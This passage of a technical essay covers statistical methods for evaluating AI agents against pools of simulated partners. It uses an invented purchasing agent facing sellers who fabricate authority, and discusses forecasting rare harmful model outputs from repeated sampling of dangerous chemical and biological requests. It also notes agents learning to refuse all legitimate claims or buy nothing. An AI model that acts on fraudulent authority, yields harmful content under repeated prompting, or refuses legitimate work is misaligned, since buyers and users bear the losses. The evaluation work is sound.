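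One incident shows that the share of such partners is above zero but not how large it is, so an evaluator who adds a group of cooperating agents to a pool has to choose its weight by judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers unintended communication between agents, including how the model responds to messages from outside agents, in a separate section from its forecasts, which are based on simulating past internal Codex traffic.

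## Reweighting test results toward deployment partners

Evaluators who have estimated the deployment shares don't have to rerun a test whose pool had the wrong proportions. They can keep the diverse pool, with all the failures it turned up, and correct the average afterwards. To do this, they multiply each run's result by its partner's importance weight:

w(b) = p(b) / q(b).

If a partner is ten times as common in the pool as in deployment, its weight is 0.1, and ten failures with it count as one. The method rests on a single identity. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(b) leaves the deployment average unchanged:

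A(p) = Σ p(b) f(b) = Σ q(b) × [p(b) / q(b)] × f(b) = Σ q(b) w(b) f(b).

The last expression is an average over the pool, so ordinary test runs can estimate it. Let Fᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let bᵢ be the partner in that run. The estimate from n runs is then

(1/n) × Σ w(bᵢ) Fᵢ.

For the invented purchasing agent and its five types of seller, with 200 runs each, the calculation is as follows.

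| Seller type | Weight | Failures in 200 runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard bargainer | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Confused | 0.225 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Fabricated authority | 0.0245 | 40 | 0.98 |
| Absurd claims | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | 150 | 5.33 |

Dividing 5.33 by 1,000 runs gives 0.53%, the deployment-weighted rate from the first section. The two failures with hard bargainers count for nearly as much as the other 148 together, and the 100 failures with absurd sellers combined count for a twentieth of one failure.

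### How many runs a weighted test is worth

If a few runs carry most of the weight, chance in those runs decides the result. The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that a set of unequally weighted runs is roughly worth:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the seller test, the run weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,773, so the effective sample size is about 361. The 200 runs with routine sellers have 70% of the weight, and the 400 runs with the two fraudulent types have 0.5%.

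That figure suggests that the evaluators wasted almost two thirds of their runs, but here it is misleading. The formula assumes that chance affects every run equally, and a run with a routine seller always has the same outcome in this example. The actual standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, comes from

SE² = Σ p(b)² f(b) [1 − f(b)] / n(b),

where n(b) is the number of runs with type b. Routine sellers add nothing to this sum because f(b) is zero, and hard bargainers account for 88% of it. The standard error is about 0.19 percentage points. If the evaluators had drawn 1,000 sellers at deployment frequencies, it would have been 0.23. The diverse pool therefore gives a slightly better forecast than a realistic one of the same size, and is worth about 1,500 realistic runs rather than 361.

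This result depends on knowing that the agent never fails with a routine seller. In practice, evaluators would know only that it hadn't failed in 200 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Since routine sellers make up 70% of purchases, failures with them could add up to about one percentage point to the overall failure rate, twice the estimate. A standard error calculated from the observed failures would miss this, because a seller type with no observed failures adds nothing to it.

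If the true rate with routine sellers were 1%, the standard error would be 0.53 points, compared with 0.35 for 1,000 realistic runs. An estimate based on the effective sample size would be close, at 0.58. Evaluators should therefore report both the standard error and the effective sample size. A low effective sample size is a warning that they have few runs with the partners the agent will meet most often, even when those runs have gone well so far.

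### Where the correction breaks down

Reweighting can't account for a type of partner that never appeared in testing. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues give the condition for an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions: the pool share q(b) must be above zero wherever a failure can occur in deployment. If the evaluators leave sellers with fabricated authority out of the pool, the forecast drops only from 0.53% to 0.43%, but the expected loss from the two costly types drops from $1,005 per 1,000 purchases to $25, because those sellers cause nearly all of it.

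Evaluators can sometimes notice the gap because the weights should average 1 over the pool, and without these sellers they average 0.995. This check works only if the missing type is on the evaluators' list of deployment partners. Otherwise, the estimated shares of the known types will add up to 100% and the weights will average 1 despite the gap.

Misjudging the share of each partner type causes a different error, proportional to the mistake. If 9% of sellers are confused rather than 4.5%, and the extra ones replace routine sellers, the true failure rate is 0.71%. More test runs don't reduce this error, because the estimate still converges on the wrong number.

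A type can also be too broad to have a single failure rate. Suppose half of the test sellers with fabricated authority claim to speak for the buyer's finance director and fool the agent 35% of the time. The other half claim to speak for a courier and fool it 5% of the time. The average is the 20% in the table. If nine out of ten such sellers in the real market use the finance director, the true rate for the type is 32%, and its contribution to the forecast rises from 0.098 to 0.157 points. The weight corrects the proportions between types but not the mix within each type, which the pool's designers set. Dividing the type in two solves this, but each half then has fewer runs, and there are two deployment shares to estimate, each from fewer logged cases.

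The method also assumes that f(b) is the same whatever the pool contains. An agent that keeps notes from one run to the next breaks this assumption. After meeting fraudsters in two of every five runs, it may become more suspicious of everyone and so do better against fraudsters than it would in a market where fraud is rare. Evaluators can avoid this by clearing the agent's memory between runs, or by weighting whole sequences of runs if the memory is part of what they want to test.

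### Weights for partners without categories

Many generated partners have no label that anyone could look up in a log. If a partner is a program with known probabilities for each move, evaluators can do without types. Let g be the test partner and h a model of how real partners behave, such as one cloned from recordings. The probability of a whole interaction is the product of the partner's probabilities and the agent's probabilities at each step. In the ratio between the two interactions, the agent's probabilities cancel, which leaves

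w(run) = Π h(mₜ | history) / g(mₜ | history),

where the product runs over the partner's moves mₜ. Evaluators therefore need no access to the inside of the agent under test.

This formula becomes less reliable as interactions get longer. Suppose that at every move the ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, so that the test partner is almost indistinguishable from a real one. The effective sample size of 1,000 runs is about 820 if each run has 20 moves, but about 19 if each has 400. Feng, Yan and colleagues cite a proof that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of reweighted choices. For the same reason, evaluators can't weight a conversation by the probability of its words. Two sellers may use the same trick in different words, and the ratios for hundreds of words would obscure any difference between their tactics.

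Free-text partners therefore need a shorter description. One approach is to sort real interactions and test partners with the same classifier, as Sarkar and colleagues did when they matched 25 people's play to their eight generated conventions. If the test pool had equal shares of all eight, the five conventions that people used would get weights of about 4, 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, based on how often people's play matched each one, and the other three would get zero. A thousand weighted runs would then be about as precise as 370 unweighted ones. More than half of the situations matched no convention clearly, though, and the weights leave them out.

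Evaluators can also compute weights without categories by training a classifier on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations to estimate the probability c that a conversation is real. If the classifier is accurate, c equals p/(p + q), where p and q are the conversation's probabilities in deployment and in testing, so the weight p/q equals c/(1 − c). A simulated conversation with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

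Such a classifier may identify simulated partners by their LLM writing style instead of their behaviour, which would give almost all of them a weight near zero. The few it mistook for real partners would then determine the score. Evaluators can reduce this problem by first converting each conversation into a list of moves, such as the opening price, the size of each concession and any claim of authority. They should also leave out the agent's side of the conversation, or the classifier may learn to tell the old agent from the new one.

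Researchers already describe game-playing partners in a similar way. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) summarise each candidate cook by counting events, such as picking up or putting down an object, when it plays with its best response. They then use the counts to select a varied set of test partners. Evaluators could count the same events in recordings of people to estimate how common each kind of cook is.

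### Making partners hostile on purpose

Evaluators can also build a pool specifically to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible, rather than reweight one built for another purpose. This usually means including dangerous partners far more often than the agent will meet them in deployment. Research on self-driving cars has taken this approach furthest. Crashes are so rare that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

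Feng, Yan and colleagues began with a simulation of ordinary traffic, based on recordings of drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The data, about 186 million points, were limited to highways in dry weather and daylight. At each second, a simulated car chooses among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration. It chooses each one as often as the recorded drivers did in similar situations.

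They then made some of these cars hostile at chosen moments:

1. For each car near the one under test, the simulation multiplies the natural probability of every manoeuvre by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. The researchers call the product *criticality*.
2. The car with the highest total criticality becomes the hostile one for that second, as long as its total is above a threshold. All other cars drive normally.
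3. The hostile car chooses its manoeuvre from a mixture of two distributions, one following natural frequencies and one following criticality.
4. The simulation records the ratio between the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre and its probability in the mixture. The product of these ratios is the weight of the run.

Mixing in natural behaviour gives every manoeuvre in the recordings a nonzero probability in the test. It also limits the weights, since with a half-and-half mixture a single hostile moment can at most double the weight of a run. The researchers changed only about 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the car under test, or fewer than two in a typical 400-metre run, so there were few ratios to multiply.

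Criticality is p(b) × f(b) from the seller table. A pool built from criticality alone would give 47% of its runs to hard bargainers, 34% to confused sellers, 18% to fabricated authority, 1% to absurd claims and none to routine sellers. If half of the pool instead followed deployment frequencies, routine sellers would get 35% of the runs, and the standard error would still fall from 0.19 to about 0.15 points. If evaluators want to forecast dollar losses instead of failures, and the only losses that matter are $10 to hard bargainers and $1,000 to fabricated authority, nearly all of the critical runs should go to fabricated authority. Absurd claims get few runs in any case, because even a high failure rate doesn't make up for their rarity.

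The researchers treat the car under test as a black box, so they took the crash probabilities in step 1 from standard models of car driving. If a model is a poor stand-in for the car, the test needs more runs, but the test's estimate stays unbiased.

The researchers tested two simulated self-driving cars, one that follows standard driving formulas and one trained by trial and error, until they knew each car's crash rate to within about 30%. The formula-based car needed 87,400 runs instead of 43.9 million, about 500 times fewer. The trained car crashed less often and needed 23,200 runs instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. With other mixtures, the trained car's average ranged from 2,270 to 9,400 runs, so the speed-up is approximate.

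The researchers checked the method by comparing the weighted results with a very long simulation of ordinary traffic. The trained car crashed in 4.6% of the runs with hostile traffic but only about once in six million ordinary runs. After weighting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those in ordinary traffic to within the 30% margin. This is strong evidence that the weights work, because even a twofold error would probably have shown up.

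Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-designed rule for hostile behaviour with a learned neural network. Most of any drive contains no danger and is useless for training, so they removed those moments from the training data, about 99.8% of all time steps in their basic highway test. They rewarded the network for making the final crash estimate less variable, rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

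In one variant, the researchers let the network learn from traffic that it controlled itself. The number of crashes rose steadily during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. The network may have become better at causing one kind of crash while neglecting others. Anyone who generates hostile partners for AI agents could make the same mistake, because a generator that finds more failures does not necessarily give a better estimate of how often they occur.

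In the working version, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic, so the average crash had a weight of about one in 20,000. The weighted rates of crash types, crash severity and near misses matched those in ordinary traffic. The test was about 2,100 times faster than ordinary driving on a simulated highway and 2,400 times faster at a simulated German roundabout.

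The team then drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic that the car's software treated as real. The crash estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs, too many to drive, so the track results lack the independent check that the simulations had.

In all of these experiments, the natural traffic is itself a model, so the checks show that weighting reproduces the model's crash rate, but not that it reproduces the rate on real roads. Feng, Yan and colleagues treat a manoeuvre with a natural frequency of zero as impossible. Their method therefore makes rare behaviour more common, but the hostile cars never attempt anything that no recorded driver did in a similar situation. Their model also has every car finish a lane change within one second.

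Michigan Engineering (2023) quotes Shuo Feng, who led both studies, as saying that the approach will also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems. It could also be used to test purchasing agents. A simulated seller would bargain normally until the agent refused an offer. If real sellers respond to a refusal by inventing an authorisation 0.1% of the time, and the test seller does so 20% of the time, then a run with a refusal gets a weight of 0.005 when the seller invents an authorisation and about 1.25 when it doesn't. The 0.1% would be hard to estimate. Traffic researchers could count how often drivers brake or change lanes, but few records show what sellers do after an AI agent refuses them.

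### Hard practice cases and false expectations

If an agent learns from a pool, the pool's proportions can also distort the agent's behavior. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that learns to drive on roads that are sometimes icy. Ice is rare but hard to see, so a training program that selects difficult conditions will include a lot of it, and the car will learn to drive slowly even in fine weather. Weighting the test results would give this overcautious driving a correct score, but the car would still drive too slowly.

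The same could happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose that 2% of honest sellers have real permission to exceed the price limit. At deployment frequencies, about one in five claims of permission is false. In a pool where a fifth of the sellers fabricate authority, more than nine in ten claims are false. An agent that learned from this pool would have good reason to refuse every claim, and most of the sellers it turned away in the real market would be honest.

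Jiang and colleagues prove that changed proportions cause this problem only when the agent can't tell which condition it is in. If a car can see the ice, its developers can have it practise on ice as often as they like. If the ice is hidden, they could avoid the problem by sampling it at its true frequency, but then the car would rarely practise on ice.

Their method, SAMPLR, keeps the difficult conditions and corrects what the agent learns from them:

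1. The program chooses a training condition in which the agent still has a lot to learn.
2. At each step, the program considers only what the agent has observed so far. It calculates how likely each hidden condition would be, given those observations, at the true frequencies.
3. It draws a hidden condition from those probabilities, and simulates what the agent's next action would lead to.
4. The agent learns from this simulated outcome instead of the one in the difficult condition.

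With SAMPLR, a car on a road with hidden ice still encounters the situations that ice produces, but if nothing it has seen suggests ice, it learns from outcomes that mostly come from dry roads. SAMPLR replaces each outcome with one drawn in the right proportions, rather than changing how much the outcome counts, as importance weights would. Jiang and colleagues report that agents trained this way learned robust behaviour in two test domains where the same training method without the correction failed.

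SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which exists for many games but not for conversations with people. It also requires the true frequencies, or an estimate of them, and assumes that the training conditions include everything the agent will meet. It cannot correct for a condition missing from training, just as weighting test results cannot account for a partner missing from the test.

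### Extrapolating from the tail of a small test

Reweighting relies on failures that the test has produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer can infer when the test has produced none. For example, a model may refuse all 1,000 test requests for dangerous information, but it will receive millions of requests after release.

Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, uses the fact that a model that refuses a request may comply once if a developer sends the same request thousands of times. The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Two requests that the model refused once each can have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the difference indicates how close the model is to failing on each.

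The researchers rank the test requests by this probability and look at how fast it rises toward the top of the list. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. They find that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in ten thousand. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Extending the pattern gives about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. A value of 1.8 corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%, though no request in the test came near it.

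Jones and colleagues fit the pattern using only the ten highest probabilities in the test. They transform each probability P into a score, ψ = −log(−log P), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. With only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

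They tried this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using an LLM to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

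The average error over all sizes was much larger, about a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of those misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller experiment that checked replies for useful instructions, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

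This method would help with Huang and colleagues' whimsical buyers. Estimating the elicitation probability of each tactic would show whether GPT-5's losses came from a few tactics that always work or from many that rarely do. Evaluators could also use the upper tail of these probabilities to forecast how often the best of 100 times as many tactics would work, which is what matters to an attacker with time to search.

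The forecast would still cover only more tactics of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when the two differ. If the test pool contains too many absurd buyers, the method predicts the worst case for a larger pool with the same excess. Jones and colleagues also note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and a widely used model receives far more requests than that.

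OpenAI's deployment simulation, published 16 months later, mostly solves the problem that Jones and colleagues left open by drawing test messages from real traffic. But it counts failures and doesn't extrapolate from near failures. Evaluators could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on real opening messages.

### When the choice of partners changes the ranking

A developer who only wants to know which of two agents is better may not need the deployment shares at all. The difference between their deployment failure rates is

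Σ p(b) [f₁(b) − f₂(b)].

If one agent fails less often than another with every partner in the pool, it ranks higher however those partners are weighted. The weights can change the ranking when each agent does better with some of the partners. Publishing results for each partner would let readers check which case applies.

There is little evidence on how often rankings change in practice, but Wang, Chuang and colleagues provide some. They compared their agent, CooT, with three others in an Overcooked kitchen. CooT adapts to a new teammate by reading a record of their most recent games together. Two of the other agents, HSP and MEP, are trained with a varied population of partners, and the third imitates recorded games. The researchers tested the agents first with ten partners selected for diversity, then with two sets drawn at random from the candidate partners they had generated. They also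 had 36 people play with all four agents in the same kitchen. The table gives the average score with each group.

| Agent | Diverse partners | Random set A | Random set B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

The researchers' conclusion that relative performance is stable across the three generated sets holds for the imitating agent, which came last each time, but not for the other three agents. Among those, CooT came third, second and first. Many of the gaps between the three are no larger than the variation between training runs of the same agent, so the sets don't seem to have separated them reliably.

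Replacing generated partners with people changed the results more. HSP fell from first place in the diverse set to last, and the imitating agent nearly matched MEP. HSP trained with the same kind of generated partner that the test used, which may have raised its scores with those partners. But CooT learned from the same population and still did best with people, so this can't be the whole explanation. The conditions also differed, because each person played eight rounds with an agent, while the generated partners played 50 games in a row. All three generated sets came from one pool of candidates, and none was weighted to reflect how people cook. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold in deployment.

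Evaluations still usually weight test partners equally. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) tests an agent called PIP in a cooking game where players see only their surroundings. For each kitchen, the researchers trained 24 candidate partners, kept 12 that behaved differently from one another, and reported the unweighted average score. In the open kitchen, PIP scored 249, compared with 166 for GOAT and 163 for GAMMA, an earlier method that also trains with partners from a generative model. PIP still scored highest when 66 people played with the three agents instead. In another kitchen, PIP led the next agent by only 25.4 to 24.0. That margin was well within the error of the averages, and even a modest change in the weights could have put a different agent first.

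## Allowing for a wrong estimate of the partners

Importance weights turn a test score into a forecast, but errors in the estimated deployment shares carry over into that forecast. An evaluator who distrusts those shares could instead report the worst-case score, which for the invented purchasing agent is 50% rather than 0.53%. *Distributionally robust evaluation* lies between the two. The evaluator considers every distribution of partners within a stated distance of the estimate and reports the highest average failure rate among them. The true failure rate can't be higher than this if the true distribution lies within that distance and the measured failure rate for each partner is right.

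Researchers mostly use this idea to train models that hold up when conditions change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) instead uses it to test a finished model, as an evaluator would.

### Reassigning a share of the encounters

The simplest distance is *total variation*, the share of encounters that would have to change partner type to turn one distribution into the other. If p is the estimate and r is another distribution over the same types, then

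TV(r, p) = ½ × Σ |r(b) − p(b)|.

The sum is halved because it counts each reassigned encounter twice, once for the type it is moved from and once for the type it is moved to.

If a share d of encounters may move, the worst distribution takes them from the partners that cause the fewest failures and gives them to the partner that causes the most. In the seller example, routine sellers become absurd ones. Each reassigned purchase raises the chance of failure from 0% to 50%, so the worst average is

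0.53% + 50% × d,

as long as there are routine sellers left to reassign, which means up to d = 70%. The table gives the result for this agent and for the alternative from the first section, which never falls for either kind of fraud but fails 4% of the time with hard bargainers and with confused sellers.

| Share d that may move | Original agent | Fraud-proof agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53% | 1.18% |
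| 1% | 1.03% | 1.22% |
| 5% | 3.03% | 1.38% |
| 20% | 10.53% | 1.98% |
| 95% | 47.8% | 4.00% |

When d = 0, the result is the average case under the estimate, and it approaches the worst case when nearly all encounters may move. Which row applies depends on how much the reader trusts the data, so it is better for evaluators to publish the formula than a single row.

The original agent is the better choice only while d is below about 1.4%. A company choosing between the two agents therefore only has to decide whether more than 1.4% of its purchases could shift in the worst possible way, and doesn't need an exact value for d.

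The formula needs the agent's failure rate with each type of partner, so it covers only types that the evaluators have tested. To allow for an unknown type, they can assume that the agent always fails with it. The bound for the original agent then becomes 0.53% + d, or 1.53% at d = 1%.

A change in a partner's share counts the same in total variation however rare that partner was to begin with. At d = 1%, absurd sellers make up 1.01% of the worst market, 101 times their estimated share. Moving 1% of purchases from routine sellers to hard bargainers uses as much of the allowance, although most people would find that change far easier to believe.

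### Limiting how fast a rare partner can grow

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier to compare simulated personalities with real ones, does take rarity into account:

KL(r, p) = Σ r(b) log [r(b) / p(b)].

Here the evaluator allows every r with KL(r, p) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the chosen radius. The failure rate in deployment is then at most the largest Σ r(b) f(b) over that set, a bound that *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) gives in general form.

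Nobody has to search through all these distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a long survey of the field, includes an identity due to Donsker and Varadhan, from which it follows that for any α > 0

Σ r(b) f(b) ≤ α KL(r, p) + α log Σ p(b) exp[f(b)/α].

Replacing KL(r, p) with its limit ρ and choosing the α that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the worst average:

min over α > 0 of { αρ + α log Σ p(b) exp[f(b)/α] }.

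In the worst distribution, partner b's share is proportional to p(b) exp[f(b)/α], so the partners with the highest failure rates gain share and those with the lowest lose it.

For the original agent and ρ = 0.01, with natural logarithms, the best α is about 0.18 and the worst average failure rate is 0.83%. In the market that produces this rate, fabricated authority has grown from 0.49% to 1.4% of purchases and absurd claims from 0.01% to 0.15%. About 2.5% of purchases have changed type. Under total variation, the worst case would move all of that 2.5% to absurd sellers and raise the failure rate to 1.78%.

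KL divergence excludes any partner to which the estimate gives zero probability, which is a serious limitation for evaluators worried about exotic partners. The ratio r(b)/p(b) is infinite for any r that includes such a partner, so no finite radius allows r to include that partner. Suppose the company's logs contain no absurd sellers and the evaluators enter their share as 0%. The worst average then can't exceed 20%, the failure rate with fabricated authority, even though the test pool showed a 50% failure rate with absurd claims. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proves that this exclusion also holds when KL divergence is only one part of a combined distance.

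Some versions of total variation can add a partner that the estimate leaves out. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, most work on total variation uses a restricted set that excludes anything missing from the estimate. With absurd sellers entered at zero, the restricted version gives 0.73% at d = 1%, compared with 1.03% for the full one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) defines the distance directly so that the set can include outcomes missing from the estimate. Evaluators who borrow a formula should check which version it assumes. With KL divergence, they can give every tested partner a small positive share, such as the upper limit consistent with the logs for a type that never appears in them.

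Another option is an optimal transport distance, such as the earth mover's distance. The evaluator sets a penalty for changing each type of partner into each other type and limits the average penalty per encounter. Suppose that changing a seller into an absurd one has a penalty of 10, any other change has a penalty of 1, and the limit is 0.02. In the worst market within that limit, 2% of purchases change to sellers who fabricate authority, and the failure rate rises to 0.93%. Using the whole limit on absurd sellers would change only 0.2% of purchases and raise the rate to 0.63%. The evaluator can therefore account for plausibility without excluding any type of partner. However, the result is only as reliable as the penalties, and the factor of ten here is a guess.

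### When one failure costs far more than the rest

All of these figures count failures equally. Suppose a failure with the absurd seller costs $10,000 and any other failure costs $10. Over 1,000 purchases at the estimated shares, the expected loss is about $500 from the absurd seller and about $53 from all other failures. The absurd seller appears once in 10,000 purchases and causes less than 1% of the failures, but it accounts for 90% of the expected loss.

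The total now depends almost entirely on the absurd seller's true share. The expected loss per 1,000 purchases is $103 if that share is 0.001% and $5,053 if it is 0.1%. Entering the share as zero removes nine tenths of the loss from the forecast, and KL divergence can't restore it.

Robust evaluation makes this dependence visible but doesn't reduce it. With d = 1%, the worst expected loss per 1,000 purchases is about $50,600, more than 90 times the plain estimate. With KL divergence and ρ = 0.01, it is about $19,000. The two numbers differ because they use different distances, and we can't choose between them using the test data. When how often a severe failure happens depends on a guessed share, the expected loss mostly reflects the guess, so quoting it to the nearest dollar is misleading.

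Evaluators can help a company more by telling it how common absurd sellers would have to be to change its decision. Suppose a person could check each purchase for $2 and would always catch absurd claims. An encounter with an absurd seller costs $5,000 on average, so the check pays for itself if such sellers account for more than 0.04% of purchases, four times the estimate. People can reasonably debate whether the share could be that high, even if none of them can say whether it is 0.01% or 0.02%.

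Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single loss is too large to absorb. A company making 1,000 purchases a year would lose nothing to absurd sellers in about 95% of years and $10,000 or more in the rest. If a $10,000 loss would bankrupt the company, it shouldn't base its decision on the average loss of $500 a year.

### Other rules for choosing an agent

Robust evaluation is one of several ways to turn results with many partners into a choice between agents. *Minimax loss* picks the agent whose result with its worst partner is least bad. *Minimax regret* does the same with regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best result anyone could get with that partner. *Conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, averages over the worst few percent of encounters, which an evaluator finds by ranking encounters by the agent's failure rate with each partner. In the seller example,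 absurd claims, fabricated authority and confused sellers together make up exactly the worst 5% for the original agent, and its average failure rate with them is 5.66%.

The rules differ most in how they treat impossible partners. Suppose the evaluators add a sixth seller that alters the order after it is signed, so every run with it counts as a failure whatever the agent does. Its estimated share is zero. The table gives each rule's score for the original agent and then for the fraud-proof agent. Lower scores are better.

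| Rule | Five sellers | With the impossible seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average at the estimated shares | 0.53% / 1.18% | 0.53% / 1.18% |
| Total variation, d = 5% | 3.03% / 1.38% | 5.53% / 6.18% |
| Worst 5% of encounters | 5.66% / 4.00% | 5.66% / 4.00% |
| Minimax loss | 50% / 4% | 100% / 100% |
| Minimax regret | 50% / 4% | 50% / 4% |

The impossible seller makes the agents look identical under minimax loss and, worse, reverses their ranking under total variation. In both agents' worst markets, the added share now goes to the impossible seller, so the agents differ only in their results at the estimated shares. The original agent's weakness with absurd claims no longer affects the comparison. Evaluators can prevent this by applying the total-variation formula to regret instead of failures, which gives the same figures as with five sellers.

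The average over the worst 5% leaves out the new seller because the seller's estimated share is zero. Taking this average is equivalent to a robust evaluation in which each partner's share can be at most 20 times its estimate, and 20 times zero is zero. The average would leave out a new kind of fraud for the same reason.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared three of these rules by training an agent under each. One of their tests was a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The training pool had nine fixed strategies, including always cooperating, always defecting and copying the other player's last move. The researchers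 then tested the agents with 512 random variations on those strategies.

| Rule used in training | Average, training partners | Worst result, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Average, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 |
| Minimax loss | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 |

Each agent did best on the measure its rule optimises. The minimax-loss agent learned to defect almost always, because its worst partner always defects, and it had no sensible response to a partner who cooperated. Its regret of 9 probably comes from playing its own copy, when both defect and earn 3 instead of 12. A purchasing agent could satisfy the same rule by refusing every offer, because it would never agree to forbidden terms. The loss therefore has to include missed good deals, or every rule in the seller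 table will favour an agent that buys nothing.

When the partners changed, the agent trained for the equal-weight average lost its lead on that measure, but it trailed by only 0.27 points. The researchers also ran a cooking test, where the minimax-loss agent had the best average with every group of partners. This result is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the minimax-loss agent also beat the equal-weight agent on the equal-weight average over the training partners (266.9 to 209.7), which would not happen if the equal-weight agent were fully trained. Minimax training probably just helped the agent learn faster, as Villin and colleagues suggest.

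To keep impossible partners from dominating minimax loss, Villin and colleagues assume that for each partner at least two policies get different scores. This assumption excludes the seller that alters the order, but it would allow one with which the best agent fails 99% of the time and all others 100%. Using regret solves this problem too, since no agent's regret with that seller could exceed one percentage point. But calculating regret requires estimating the best response to every partner, and a poor estimate distorts the result. Villin and colleagues suspect that this is why minimax regret did worse than minimax loss in the kitchen.

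Their analysis also covers partners who behave slightly differently from the ones in the pool. If every real partner is within ε of some tested partner, the agent's result changes by less than

ε T² R / 2,

where T is the number of rounds, R is the largest reward in a round, and ε measures how far the partners' probabilities for each move differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, with ε = 0.5, T = 3 and R = 5, this allows a change of 11.25 points in a game where nobody can score more than 15. The worst results in the experiment didn't fall at all for any of the three agents in the table. The formula is too loose to be useful in a long negotiation, because the allowance grows with the square of the number of rounds.

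### Finding a value for d

A large log makes it seem that d can be smaller than it should be. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports a result by Lam that, for a related distance, a radius shrinking in proportion to 1/N is enough to allow for the chance error in a sample of N. For the 200,000 purchases in the company's log, allowing for chance error alone would raise the forecast from 0.533% to about 0.539%. This allowance doesn't cover sellers who change their behaviour or labelling mistakes in the log.

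The share of wrong labels in the log sets a rough upper limit on the total variation that labelling errors can cause. If a careful reader rechecks a random sample of the log and finds that 1% of the labels are wrong, correcting every error in the log would move at most about 1% of purchases between types. So d should be at least 1%, plus an allowance for the size of the sample.

To allow for changes in the market, the company needs evidence from other periods or places. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) measure how much voting data differ between cities in Michigan and use this to estimate a KL radius for a policy that encourages people to vote. The company could compare its seller shares from one quarter to the next in the same way. If it has eight such changes and nothing distinguishes the next one from them, the chance that the next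 change exceeds the largest so far is one in nine, so using the largest as the radius gives only modest confidence. Blanchet and colleagues warn that the method works only if the new environment differs in the same kinds of ways as the old ones did.

The errors that Williams and colleagues found in their ChatGPT forecasts are another starting point. Changes in user messages accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A factor like this is better suited to limiting how much each partner's share can grow than to limiting total variation. If no seller type can exceed 2.5 times its estimated share, the original agent's failure rate can't exceed 1.33%. With a factor of five, the limit is 2.17%. These factors describe misbehaviour rates in chat, though, so applying them to the shares of seller types in a market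 is an assumption. The larger errors from the test setup are a reason to doubt the measured failure rates f(b) rather than the shares.

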